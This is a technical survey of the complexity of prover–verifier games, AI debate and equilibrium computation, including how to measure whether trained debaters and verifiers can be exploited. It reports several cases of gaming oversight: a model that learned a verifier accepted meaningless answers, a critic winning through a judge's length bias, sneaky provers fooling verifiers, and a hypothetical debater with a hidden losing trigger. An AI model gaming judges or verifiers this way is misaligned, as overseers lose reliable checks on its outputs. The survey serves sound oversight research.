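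A verifier that goes first can commit to saying yes only when it receives a 1, which the prover can't send if the bit is 0. The prover then does best to reveal the bit. But if the prover has to choose its strategy before it learns the bit, the logarithm makes its average loss against this verifier infinite whatever it does. Smoothing q so that it stays between 0.01 and 0.99 makes the average loss finite, at 3.33 if the prover reveals the bit and 6.64 if it sends blanks. Anil and colleagues smooth the verifier's loss in a similar way when they analyse training.

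If the players choose at the same time, every complete and sound pair of strategies is still a Nash equilibrium, but so is the pair in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends blanks, because neither gains by changing alone. The four orders in the last row fail because a verifier that already knows the question can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right. The definition of equilibrium does not require the verifier to have a way to work out which is right.

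The order of play also affects learning. For a version of the bit game with several kinds of blank, Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to the informative equilibrium when the players move simultaneously, but to blanks when the prover moves first.

### More messages and more provers

The guarantee for a verifier that leads assumes that some deterministic verifier never makes a mistake. Many proof systems, such as those behind IP = PSPACE, instead use a verifier that tosses coins and errs with small probability. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that with such a verifier, a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium, nor an equilibrium a valid proof system.

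Training a verifier to minimise average loss can leave it open to exploitation. For example, one verifier might give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every question. Another might be nearly perfect except on one question in a thousand, where it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. The average loss is 0.15 for the first and less than 0.01 for the second, so training would favour the second, even though a prover could exploit it every time the rare question came up.

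Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the losses by the worst case. The verifier's loss is a + b and the prover's is a − b, where a is the verifier's highest error rate on any question whose answer is yes, and b is its highest error rate on any question whose answer is no. Both want a to be small, but the prover wants b to be large. Hammond and Adam-Day allow many messages in each direction and prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

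They also add a second prover with the same loss as the first. The two can't communicate during the questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers, much as a referee can cross-examine a forgetful player. The provers may agree on a plan and a shared random signal beforehand, so the theorem for this version uses correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate through such a signal. Hammond and Adam-Day list what each protocol can establish with unlimited provers and a polynomial-time verifier:

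| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game of Anil and colleagues | One | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, competing | One message, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | Two, competing | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many messages | PSPACE |
| The same with a second prover | Two, with the same loss | Many messages | NEXP |

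As with debate, these classes also show how hard it is to play well. If a polynomial-time prover can convince a sound polynomial-time verifier that any satisfiable formula is satisfiable, then P = NP. If the verifier tosses coins, it follows only that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve NP problems.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on programming problems, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to tell correct programs from copies in which a model had planted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, the protocols with many messages and one or two cooperating provers raised accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. With two provers, the verifier failed all ten attempts on the fewest programs. These results are only indirect evidence for the theorems,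 because the training did not use the worst-case losses or the methods for finding Stackelberg equilibria that the paper describes.

One reason to avoid those methods is the amount of computation they require. The leader has to anticipate how the follower will respond to a change in the leader's weights, and calculating this exactly uses the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for each of the follower's weights. If the follower has a million weights, that matrix has 10^12 entries.

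### Following a line to its end

Finding an equilibrium of a general-sum game is hard even when the payoffs fit in a table. In a zero-sum game, a player can find an optimal strategy by linear programming without knowing what the opponent will do. In a general-sum game, each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent among the strategies that the other player uses. Schoenebeck and Vadhan note that linear programming can find a two-player equilibrium once we know which strategies each player uses with positive probability. The hard part is finding those two sets of strategies. With 30 strategies per player, there are about 10^18 combinations to try.

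Finding an equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-complete, because one always exists and is easy to check. If the problem were NP-hard, equilibria could serve as short proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most theorists think the two classes differ. Papadimitriou defined a separate class, PPAD, for problems of this kind.

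The standard PPAD problem is End-of-Line. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines it using two circuits, S and P, that each map a bit string to one of the same length. S gives a string's successor and P its predecessor, and x links to y only if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Every string therefore has at most one link in and one link out. The all-zeros string has a link out but none in, so it begins a line. The line can't loop back, because the all-zeros string has no link in and every later string on the line already has one. Since there are finitely many strings, the line must end, and the task is to find its end or an endpoint of any other line. With 100-bit strings, a program that follows the line could need up to 2^100 steps.

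Equilibria have a similar structure. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, moves between candidate solutions along a path that always ends at an equilibrium but can be exponentially long. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four-player games, other work extended this to three players, and Chen and Deng proved it for two in 2006. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is just as hard if the allowed error shrinks polynomially as the payoff table grows.

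Nobody has proved that PPAD problems take more than polynomial time. P = NP would make them easy, since their solutions are easy to check. The best evidence of difficulty comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive PPAD-hardness from cryptographic assumptions. According to one of them, by Bitansky and colleagues, a fast algorithm for PPAD would disprove at least one of two assumptions, one about "learning with errors" (a problem behind many quantum-resistant schemes) and the other about repeated squaring.

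### Approximate equilibria and the end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The table problem is easier if we allow a constant error, such as 0.1. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta extended the sparse-strategy theorem to games that aren't zero-sum. An n × n game with payoffs between 0 and 1 always has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of O((log n)/ε²) strategies. Trying every pair of lists takes n^O((log n)/ε²) steps. This is called quasi-polynomial time because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the table.

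Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that no algorithm can do much better for a small enough constant error. Under this hypothesis, solving End-of-Line takes time 2^N, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, for circuits with a description of length N.

The proof has to fit a large problem into a small game, and *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, shows how. They start with a network of about N small players, each with two strategies and a few neighbours. Two large players each control half of the network. In one move, a large player chooses a block of about √N small players and a strategy for each, so it has about 2^√N moves. If N is 10,000, the game has n = 2^100 strategies on each side, up to smaller factors.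 An algorithm taking n^log n steps would take (2^100)^100 = 2^10,000 steps, which is no better than trying every setting of the original network. A much faster algorithm for the game would therefore give a surprisingly fast algorithm for the network.

Other lower bounds relied on the original Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, which OpenAI's algorithm refuted with a running time of 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) for n variables. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and can also count the satisfying assignments. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page refutation. The saving grows very slowly: at n = 2^100, the factor log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.66, before multiplying by the unknown constant. Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems such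 as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Braverman, Ko and Weinstein had used the original hypothesis to show that a harder task, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff, requires quasi-polynomial time. Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), distinguish this from Rubinstein's bound for finding any approximate equilibrium. The original hypothesis no longer supports the result for the best equilibrium, but a weaker assumption could replace it. For example, 3-SAT could still need time 2^(n/log n) despite the new algorithm. Since the reduction again produces a game with about 2^√n strategies, that assumption would still rule out polynomial time and give almost the same bound.

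Rubinstein's assumption is separate, but the new algorithm is relevant to it. One can write "this string is another endpoint" as a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable for each gate of the two circuits, and the algorithm then solves End-of-Line slightly faster than exhaustive search. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis for PPAD, because the hypothesis disregards logarithmic factors in the exponent and the saving is smaller than that. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, both from October 2026, still build on the hypothesis.

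*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proved Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein's "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. The conjecture is that a certain PPAD-complete problem about circuits stays hard even if a solution may violate a small constant fraction of the gates. The reduction makes the problem only slightly longer, so it preserves lower bounds of the kind Rubinstein assumed. This gives a second way to prove the quasi-polynomial bound for Nash equilibria, but it still needs the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD.

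### Replacing the table with a circuit

The quasi-polynomial algorithm is too slow for a typical circuit game, because its running time is quasi-polynomial in the size of the payoff table and therefore exponential in the size of the circuit. If each strategy is a string of k bits, each player has n = 2^k strategies, and n^(log n/ε²) becomes 2^(k²/ε²). With 100-bit strings and ε = 0.1, that is 2^1,000,000 steps, even though the circuit may have only a few hundred gates.

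Schoenebeck and Vadhan classify four questions about such games. The table shows their results for two players, next to the difficulty of the same questions when the payoffs are written out. "Approximate" allows an error that is constant or polynomially small.

| Question | Payoff table, exact | Circuit game, exact | Circuit game, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this pair of strategies an equilibrium? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
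| Is there an equilibrium in pure strategies? | P | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Find an equilibrium | PPAD-complete | EXP-hard, within NEXP-type search | S2P-hard, within Σ2P-type search |
| Is there an equilibrium that pays each player at least a given amount? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | Σ2P-complete |

A one-player game is enough to show hardness for the first question. The player can either take a payoff of 0 or choose an input to a circuit C and receive C's output as the payoff. Taking 0 is an equilibrium exactly when C never outputs 1.

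The proof for pure equilibria uses a game in which each player submits an input to C or passes. The first player gets C(x₁, x₂) if both submit, 1 if exactly one passes, and 0 if both pass. The second player gets 1 minus that amount. Suppose some x₁ makes C output 1 for every x₂. If the first player submits it, neither player can gain by changing moves, so there is a pure equilibrium. If no such x₁ exists, whichever player is getting 0 can always switch to a move that gives them 1, so there is no pure equilibrium. Deciding whether such an x₁ exists is the standard Σ2P-complete problem. Since the payoffs always add up to 1, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is just as hard when the players' interests conflict completely.

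Conflict is also enough to make finding an exact equilibrium hard, because computing the value of a zero-sum circuit game is already EXP-hard. Schoenebeck and Vadhan construct a game in which that value determines a probability in every equilibrium. They take a zero-sum game with value v and give each player the option of staying out. The first player gets 1 plus its original payoff if both play, 1 if both stay out, and 0 otherwise. The second player gets 1 minus that amount. This is a version of Pennies in which matching on "play" is worth 1 + v. In equilibrium, the second player stays out with probability (1 + v)/(2 + v), which is 0.524 for v = 0.1 and 0.474 for v = −0.1. Anyone who can find an equilibrium can therefore tell whether v is negative.

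Partial conflict may make the exact problem even harder. Linear programming on the written-out payoff table no longer works for a general-sum game, and an algorithm such as Lemke–Howson could take doubly exponential time. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's upper bound relies on guessing an equilibrium that may be exponentially long.

They also show that with more players, the problem stays hard even when a larger error is allowed. The zero-sum reductions need an error that is doubly exponentially small. With six players, an error of 1/(100N²) is small enough to encode a circuit with N gates, where N can be exponentially large. Three players each report values for the gates, and the other three punish them for neglecting any gate.

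Finding an approximate equilibrium is much closer to the zero-sum case. It is feasible in the worst case exactly when P = NP, as is estimating the value of a zero-sum circuit game. The two lists in the theorem of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta are short enough to guess, and checking them means ruling out a better deviation. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could do both. Conversely, a polynomial-time method for finding approximate equilibria would prove P = NP, since the problem is S2P-hard. None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they hold even if it is false.

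### Finding a good equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium can be trivial in a prover–verifier game with simultaneous choices. If half the answers are yes and the verifier can't tell which without help, one equilibrium is for the prover to send blank messages and the verifier to always say 0.5. The trainer wants an equilibrium in which the verifier does better, so the last row of the table is more relevant than the one above it.

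Schoenebeck and Vadhan's hard example for that row has a similar bad equilibrium. Each of two players either proposes a plan x and an objection y or stays out. If both stay out, each gets 0.1, and neither gains by entering alone. If both propose the same plan and neither objection succeeds, each gets 0.9. A player whose objection succeeds when the other's fails gets 1, and the other gets 0. An equilibrium that pays both players 0.9 exists if there is a plan against which no objection succeeds. If every plan has an objection that succeeds, one player can always gain by finding it, and no equilibrium pays both players close to 0.9.

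The theorem shows that a better equilibrium can be hard to find even when another is easy to find. It doesn't show that choosing a good equilibrium is Σ2P-hard in prover–verifier games, because this game isn't one. In the analysis of Anil and colleagues, letting the verifier commit first removes the bad equilibria, but the verifier then has to choose a strategy that works against the prover's best response to it. Computing that response can be NP-hard even when the prover sends only one message.

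### Settling for less than a best response

Asking less of the players does not always avoid the hardness. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies circuit games with many players, each of whom has the same fixed number of actions and chooses one without randomising. The only requirement is that no player chooses an action that is strictly worse than all of that player's other options. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete, as it is for pure equilibria.

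The problem remains hard in potential games, in which a single score tracks every player's gains and losses from changing action. Such games always have a pure equilibrium, because players who keep switching to better actions must reach a point where nobody can raise the score alone. Ahunbay and colleagues prove that finding an outcome in which nobody plays their worst action is complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a local optimum of this kind.

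The problem becomes easier if some players may do badly. If every player has ten actions and picks one at random, then on average at least 90 per cent of players avoid their worst action. Ahunbay and colleagues give a fast randomised algorithm that finds an outcome meeting this standard, but requiring 91 per cent makes the problem NP-hard. When the requirement is to play a best response rather than to avoid the worst action, the threshold is only 10 per cent.

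These results depend on having many players, so they have little bearing on a game between one prover and one verifier. A prover with 2^1000 possible messages can almost certainly avoid its worst one by choosing at random, since at most one message can be strictly worse than all the others. In that case, the standard is easy to meet but worthless. The results are more relevant to a large group of AI agents that each have a few options and affect one another's payoffs.

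### Paying the prover

Another approach is to change the prover's incentives. In Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali's rational proofs, the verifier pays the prover according to a rule that makes the true answer the most profitable one.

Suppose the question is whether more than half of the assignments to a formula with 100 variables satisfy it. The prover claims that a fraction p of them do. The verifier draws one assignment at random, sets b to 1 if it satisfies the formula and to 0 otherwise, and pays the prover 1 − (p − b)². The average payment is highest when p is the true fraction, and a prover who is wrong by δ loses δ² on average. The verifier evaluates the formula only once, although counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

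The weakness is that the penalty can be very small. If exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, the prover can reverse the answer by claiming that one more does. This error of 2^−100 lowers its reward by only 2^−200, a difference no training process could detect. An error of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.01, which training might detect. But if the verifier only needs to catch errors that large, it doesn't need a prover, because it could estimate the fraction to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence by sampling about 1,060 assignments.

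*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* calls the provers' loss from misleading the verifier the utility gap. It classifies protocols by whether this gap is constant, polynomially small or negligible, because smaller gaps let a protocol settle harder problems. Even a constant gap can be useful when there are two provers who can't communicate. For example, suppose the verifier wants to know whether a set of tiles can cover an exponentially large floor. It pays the provers 1/2 if they answer no. If they answer yes, it cross-examines them and pays 1 if they pass and nothing if they fail. When a tiling exists, they can always pass, so answering yes earns them 1. When none exists, they pass at most a third of the time, so answering yes earns at most 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 they would get for answering no.

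Lying therefore lowers the provers' average payment by at least 1/6, which a few hundred games would reveal. The verifier can also rely on a "no", unlike in an ordinary proof system for NEXP, where provers can always fail on purpose. But this holds only if the provers care about nothing except the payment. Provers who would gain more than 1/2 elsewhere from a false "no" could give one without being questioned, whereas the soundness of a "yes" doesn't depend on what the provers want.

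## How hard is it to check that trained players are near equilibrium?

The guarantees for debate hold at equilibrium, so someone who has trained two debaters needs to know whether some other debater could do much better against either of them. Watching the two play each other doesn't show this. For example, two programs that always choose rock in rock, paper, scissors draw every game, but a program that always chooses paper beats either of them.

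### What exploitability measures

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability as a strategy's performance against its worst-case opponent. Subtracting the value of the game shows how much that opponent gains. If the row player uses P and the column player uses Q in a game with value v, their exploitabilities are

max over Q′ of M(P, Q′) − v, and v − min over P′ of M(P′, Q).

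Adding the two cancels v, so one can assess a pair of strategies without knowing the value. The total is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, which is how *ApproxED* (2023) describes exploitability. If the total is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the two rock players have an exploitability of 1 each.

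Both formulas require a best response. In a small game, a computer can find one by searching the whole game tree. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports exact exploitability for agents playing Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice. The six-message debate in the first section has about 10^5,639 possible transcripts, so a full search is impossible. Whether a shortcut could exist depends on how the debater under test chooses its replies.

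### Debaters that always give the same reply

Suppose Alice is a fixed language model that always outputs the most probable next token. The problem is to decide whether a challenger can beat her on a given question before a deterministic judge. Alice always gives the same reply to the same transcript, so a fixed list of messages is enough to specify the challenger's strategy. If the challenger sends three messages of 200 tokens each, a winning list is 600 tokens long. Anyone can confirm that it wins by running Alice after each message and then running the judge, so the problem is in NP.

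Deciding whether a challenger can beat Alice's strategy is NP-complete. Suppose Alice always sends a blank message, and the judge rules against her exactly when the challenger's messages satisfy a certain logical formula. Finding a way to beat her then means finding a satisfying assignment.

A winning list is a short proof that someone can beat Alice, but there is no comparably short proof that nobody can, unless NP equals coNP. The same asymmetry appears in circuit games, where Schoenebeck and Vadhan proved that checking an equilibrium is coNP-complete.

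### Debaters that sample their replies

Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the challenger's best second message depends on which reply Alice gives to the first. If her replies are 1,000 bits long, a complete plan may need a different second message for each of 2^1000 replies, which is too many to write down as a proof.

In the worst case, finding a best response to a sampling debater is PSPACE-hard, because the debater can act as nature in a game against nature. The challenger and Alice take turns setting the variables of a formula, Alice sets hers by tossing coins, and the judge evaluates the formula. In the hard cases, the best challenger either always wins or almost never does, and Feigenbaum puts the chance of winning in the second case below 2^(−n^ε) for a formula with n variables and any chosen ε below 1. With 10,000 variables and ε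 = 1/2, that is less than 2^−100. It is therefore PSPACE-hard even to distinguish an Alice who always loses to the best challenger from one who almost never does. Since Alice only tosses coins, the difficulty comes from the judge and the number of turns.

The problem is in PSPACE if the challenger can look up the probability of each of Alice's replies, because a depth-first search can average over them. It is also easier when the number of turns is fixed. If the challenger sends one message and Alice replies, one can guess the message and estimate its chance of winning by sampling Alice's replies. Babai and Moran showed that Arthur–Merlin games with any fixed number of moves are in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so P = NP would make the version with a wide gap feasible for short debates.

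A trainer could make Alice deterministic by fixing her random seed, but this changes what the test measures. In Pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin has zero exploitability, but an opponent who knows the seed wins every round. Knowing the coin tosses never hurts a challenger, so the best result against a known seed, averaged over seeds, is an upper bound on what a challenger who doesn't know the seed can achieve. But the bound can be very loose, as in Pennies, and computing it still requires solving an NP-hard problem for each seed.

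### One statement each

Sampling is less of a problem in a one-shot game, because the challenger has to choose before seeing what Alice has drawn. Suppose each player chooses at random from a list of 35,000 statements. Fortnow and colleagues check such a pair of lists by asking an NP oracle one question about each. The first is whether the column player could make any statement that would earn more than, say, 0.55 on average against the row player's list. The second is whether the row player could make any statement that would keep the average payment below 0.45 against the column player's list. If both answers are no, the value of the game lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and each list is within 0.1 of optimal.

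If Alice is a model rather than a list, the trainer can make a list by sampling from her, as in the algorithm of Fortnow and colleagues. 40,000 samples are almost certainly enough to score all 2^1000 possible challengers to within 10 percentage points. The obstacle is searching for the highest-scoring challenger.

### What testing can show

Hoeffding's inequality also bounds the error in a win rate estimated from ordinary test debates. The chance that the win rate over k debates differs from the true rate by more than σ is at most 2e^(−2kσ²). Setting this bound to 0.05 for 1,000 debates gives σ = 0.043. If Alice wins 520 of 1,000 debates against one opponent, we can be 95 per cent confident that her true win rate against them is between about 48 and 56 per cent.

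This gives no information about other opponents. Suppose Alice concedes whenever her opponent's first message begins with a particular sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences, so an ordinary opponent will almost certainly never use this one. More test debates would only make the estimate of 52 per cent more precise, but an opponent who knew the sequence would win every time.

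A better test is to freeze Alice and train an adversary to beat her. If the adversary succeeds, its gain over the value of the game is a lower bound on her exploitability, apart from sampling error, because a best response would do at least as well. Failing to find an exploit doesn't give an upper bound, because the search may have missed one.

Timbers and colleagues train adversaries of this kind using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimates converge to the true exploitability. In large games, the adversaries learn to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, the self-play method behind superhuman Go and chess programs.

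*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses the same approach on Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained separate adversaries for each playing position against fixed checkpoints of Solly, and tested them over 1,000 rounds at a time. The adversaries earned an average of about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and less against later versions. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or their remaining weaknesses may have been too hard for these adversaries to find.

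### Debaters and verifiers in recent experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a best-response gap for trained language-model debaters or verifiers. The closest experiments measure related quantities.

One common method is to play checkpoints from the same training run against each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did this to measure debating skill, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did it to see when learning had settled. In the 2026 paper, Alice solved mathematics problems, Bob criticised her solutions, and a weaker model judged. Kenton and colleagues noted that the win rate in self-play could stay stable while both players changed, so they also tested each player against opponents from 5 per cent earlier and later in training. Alice seemed to stop improving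 about 40 per cent of the way through training and Bob after about 25 per cent, with no clear cycling.

This is evidence that training had slowed, but neighbouring checkpoints are likely to share blind spots. The result also depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob won on almost all prompts by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. An exploitability figure from the main experiment would therefore apply only to critics that kept to the limit. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues did freeze Alice's solutions and train Bob against them, but they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict rather than for beating Alice.

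The research group Arcadia Alignment comes closer to finding a best response in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge model scored each solution paired with each of its critiques. Within this sample, the best response to a solution is the critique that led the judge to score it lowest.

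One of the programs used a wrong formula for the expected length of a random walk. After one critique, the judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. That fell to zero after another critique, which worked out a small case where the formula gives 6 and put the true answer at 4. The true answer is 5, so the formula does fail there, but the critique's figure was also wrong. For a different flawed program, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample. Sampling can miss rare arguments. If the model writes a winning critique once in 100 attempts, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 samples will contain it.

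Arcadia Alignment's main measure was the accuracy of the solutions that survived the critiques. Selecting stronger critiques barely changed this accuracy on average, though the samples were too small to detect minor effects. Longer debates quickly become expensive to test this way. Adding 20 rebuttals to every critique brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

In their failed attempt to train prover–estimator debate, Guan and Hou used Alice's reward and her drift from the original model as indirect signs of best-response play. They write that a frozen Alice would probably have produced similar results, so Bob's accuracy is weak evidence of how exploitable he was.

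Checking a verifier means finding how often the best possible prover could get it to accept a wrong answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a verifier sound if it rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same model class, but they test verifiers against a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to honest solutions. They note that the test measures soundness better as the attacks become more comprehensive, and that they have no guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently.

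The design in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) could have produced an estimate of exploitability. In each round, Kim and Lee froze the verifier and trained a new "sneaky" model from scratch to write convincing proofs of wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The sneaky model still succeeded in the second round, but it took more training steps than in the first, which they interpret as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. They report the verifier's average scores, not the share of false proofs it would accept. The number of training steps measures how much effort an exploit takes, but exploitability doesn't depend on effort.

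Exploits sometimes turn up without a dedicated adversary. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained on mathematics with rewards from a learned verifier found that the verifier would accept meaningless answers.

### Where an upper bound can come from

A proof can cover opponents that nobody has tested. In Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, honest debaters have a dominant strategy, which guarantees Bob some chance of catching a false answer against every possible Alice. We still have to check that the deployed Bob follows that strategy. If he runs as ordinary code, we can check the code. If he is a model trained to imitate the strategy, small deviations can matter a great deal. For ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed chance of a catch is 1 in 1,024 per run, so Bob could lose the guarantee entirely by departing from the strategy in just one run in 1,024. Testing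 him on typical arguments wouldn't rule this out, because Alice chooses the arguments he faces.

For prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking Alice's average payoff instead. They argue that it shows a trainer whether training has succeeded, because it falls below a known threshold if she lacks suitable arguments. But this assumes that Bob is already close to a best response. Against a weak Bob, Alice could exceed the threshold with false answers. The payoff is also hard to measure accurately enough. Honesty may earn her only 1/4,096, and estimating an average to within half that amount would take about 124 million debates by Hoeffding's inequality, even if every payoff lay between 0 and 1.

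Some learning algorithms also have proven upper bounds on exploitability. Freund and Schapire's bound for multiplicative weights limits a player's regret, which is how far its average result falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' average regrets equals the total exploitability of their average strategies, so a bound on regret limits exploitability without a search for an adversary. No such bound is known for the training of language-model debaters, and measuring their regret would again require a best response. Even a proven bound would apply to a mixture of all the training checkpoints, while trainers usually deploy only the last one.

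*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows why regret can be more informative than worst-case performance. In its model, a proposer and a responder debate over T rounds, and even the best responder can lose every round in the worst case. Every responder is therefore worst-case optimal, including one that always agrees with the answer it sees. In one example, the protocol can make at least T/4 mistakes on average with debaters that are optimal only in this sense, but makes at most 1.5 on average with debaters that minimise worst-case regret, however long the debate lasts.

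## When can a game too large to write down be solved anyway?

Some succinct games are easy to solve. Symmetry gives the answer to the 100-bit matching game at once, and theorists have found fast algorithms for several families of games without such symmetry. These algorithms require that best responses be quick to compute and that payoffs depend on only a few summary numbers about each player's mixed strategy.

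### Battlefields and search engines

In the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. A commander with 100 troops and ten battlefields has about 4.3 trillion possible deployments. Even so, *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) showed how to compute an equilibrium in polynomial time.

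Their algorithm relies on the score being a sum over battlefields. A commander's average score therefore depends only on how likely the opponent is to send each number of troops to each battlefield, not on how the numbers sent to different battlefields are correlated. With ten battlefields and between 0 and 100 troops on each, 1,010 of these marginal probabilities capture everything about a mixed strategy that affects the average score.

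Suppose there are three battlefields, and an opponent with three troops sends 2, 1 and 0 half the time and 0, 1 and 2 the other half. If a tie counts as half a win, the average return on each number of troops is:

| Troops sent | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best response with three troops is to send two to battlefield 2 and one to either of the others, which wins 1.75 battlefields on average. In larger games, a computer can go through the battlefields one at a time and record the best total so far for each number of troops used. With 100 troops and ten battlefields, this takes about 50,000 comparisons.

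Finding an optimal strategy is now a linear program whose unknowns are the 1,010 marginals and the score they guarantee. It has one constraint for every opposing deployment, which is too many to list, but the ellipsoid method can solve it without listing them. The method starts with a region that must contain the solution and tests the region's centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the part of the region on the wrong side and repeats. It only needs to check the opponent's best response, because if that deployment can't push the score below the target, no other can.

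The marginals also have to come from a real strategy. For example, no commander can send 100 troops to every battlefield, even though each battlefield's probabilities would be valid on their own. By a standard theorem, the best-response routine is enough to check this too, and then to split the final marginals into a mixture of at most 1,011 deployments.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues prove that the method works for any zero-sum game with a fast best-response routine of this kind, provided the payoffs are linear in each player's summary numbers and there are only polynomially many of these numbers. *Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) had already solved several such games, including one between two search engines. Each engine ranks the same pages, a user looks for one page at random, and the engine that ranks it higher wins. With three equally popular pages, the ranking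 2-3-1 beats 1-2-3 two times out of three, 3-1-2 beats 2-3-1 just as often, and so does 1-2-3 against 3-1-2. Choosing among these three at random is optimal. With 50 pages there are about 3 × 10^64 rankings, but only 2,500 probabilities matter, one for each page in each position. Finding a best response then means assigning pages to positions, which computers can do quickly. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that approximate best responses are enough to find approximately optimal strategies.

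The method requires a zero-sum game. Each battlefield can have its own payoff table, and Ahmadinejad and colleagues note that without the zero-sum condition, two battlefields are enough to reproduce any two-player game given as a table. Finding an equilibrium is then PPAD-complete. Polynomial-time algorithms can also be slow in practice. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) describes the earlier algorithms for duels as too slow to use, and gives a faster one for ranking n pages, whose running time over T rounds grows as T²n^7. For 50 pages and 1,000 rounds, that is about 8 × 10^17 steps before constants and logarithmic factors.

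If troops are divisible, each player has infinitely many strategies. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give the first algorithm that approximates an equilibrium of this version in polynomial time for any budgets and battlefield values. They also show that allowing only multiples of some unit and solving the resulting finite game can fail, however small the unit is. In their example, the finite game has an exact equilibrium from which one player can gain a twelfth of the total value by sending slightly more than a permitted amount. An equilibrium among a sample of moves can therefore be a poor approximation to an equilibrium of the full game, even when the sample is very dense.

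### Does a debate have this structure?

Suppose each debater gets 1,000 words to divide among ten topics, and the judge awards each topic to whoever wrote more about it. This is the Colonel Blotto game with words in place of troops, so optimal play is easy to compute, but the verdict is worthless because it depends only on word counts.

A better judge would compare what the two sides wrote on each topic. If each debater had 1,000 stock passages for each of ten topics, 10,000 probabilities would still describe a mixed strategy. But this works only if the judge scores the topics separately. A judge might notice that Alice's passage on cost contradicts her passage on safety, and these probabilities don't show how often the two passages appear together. If the verdict can depend on the whole statement, the summary may need a separate probability for every possible statement, which would make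 it as long as the full strategy. Taking turns causes a similar problem. The sequence weights used for games like poker make the payoffs linear, but a debate has a separate weight for each of exponentially many possible histories.

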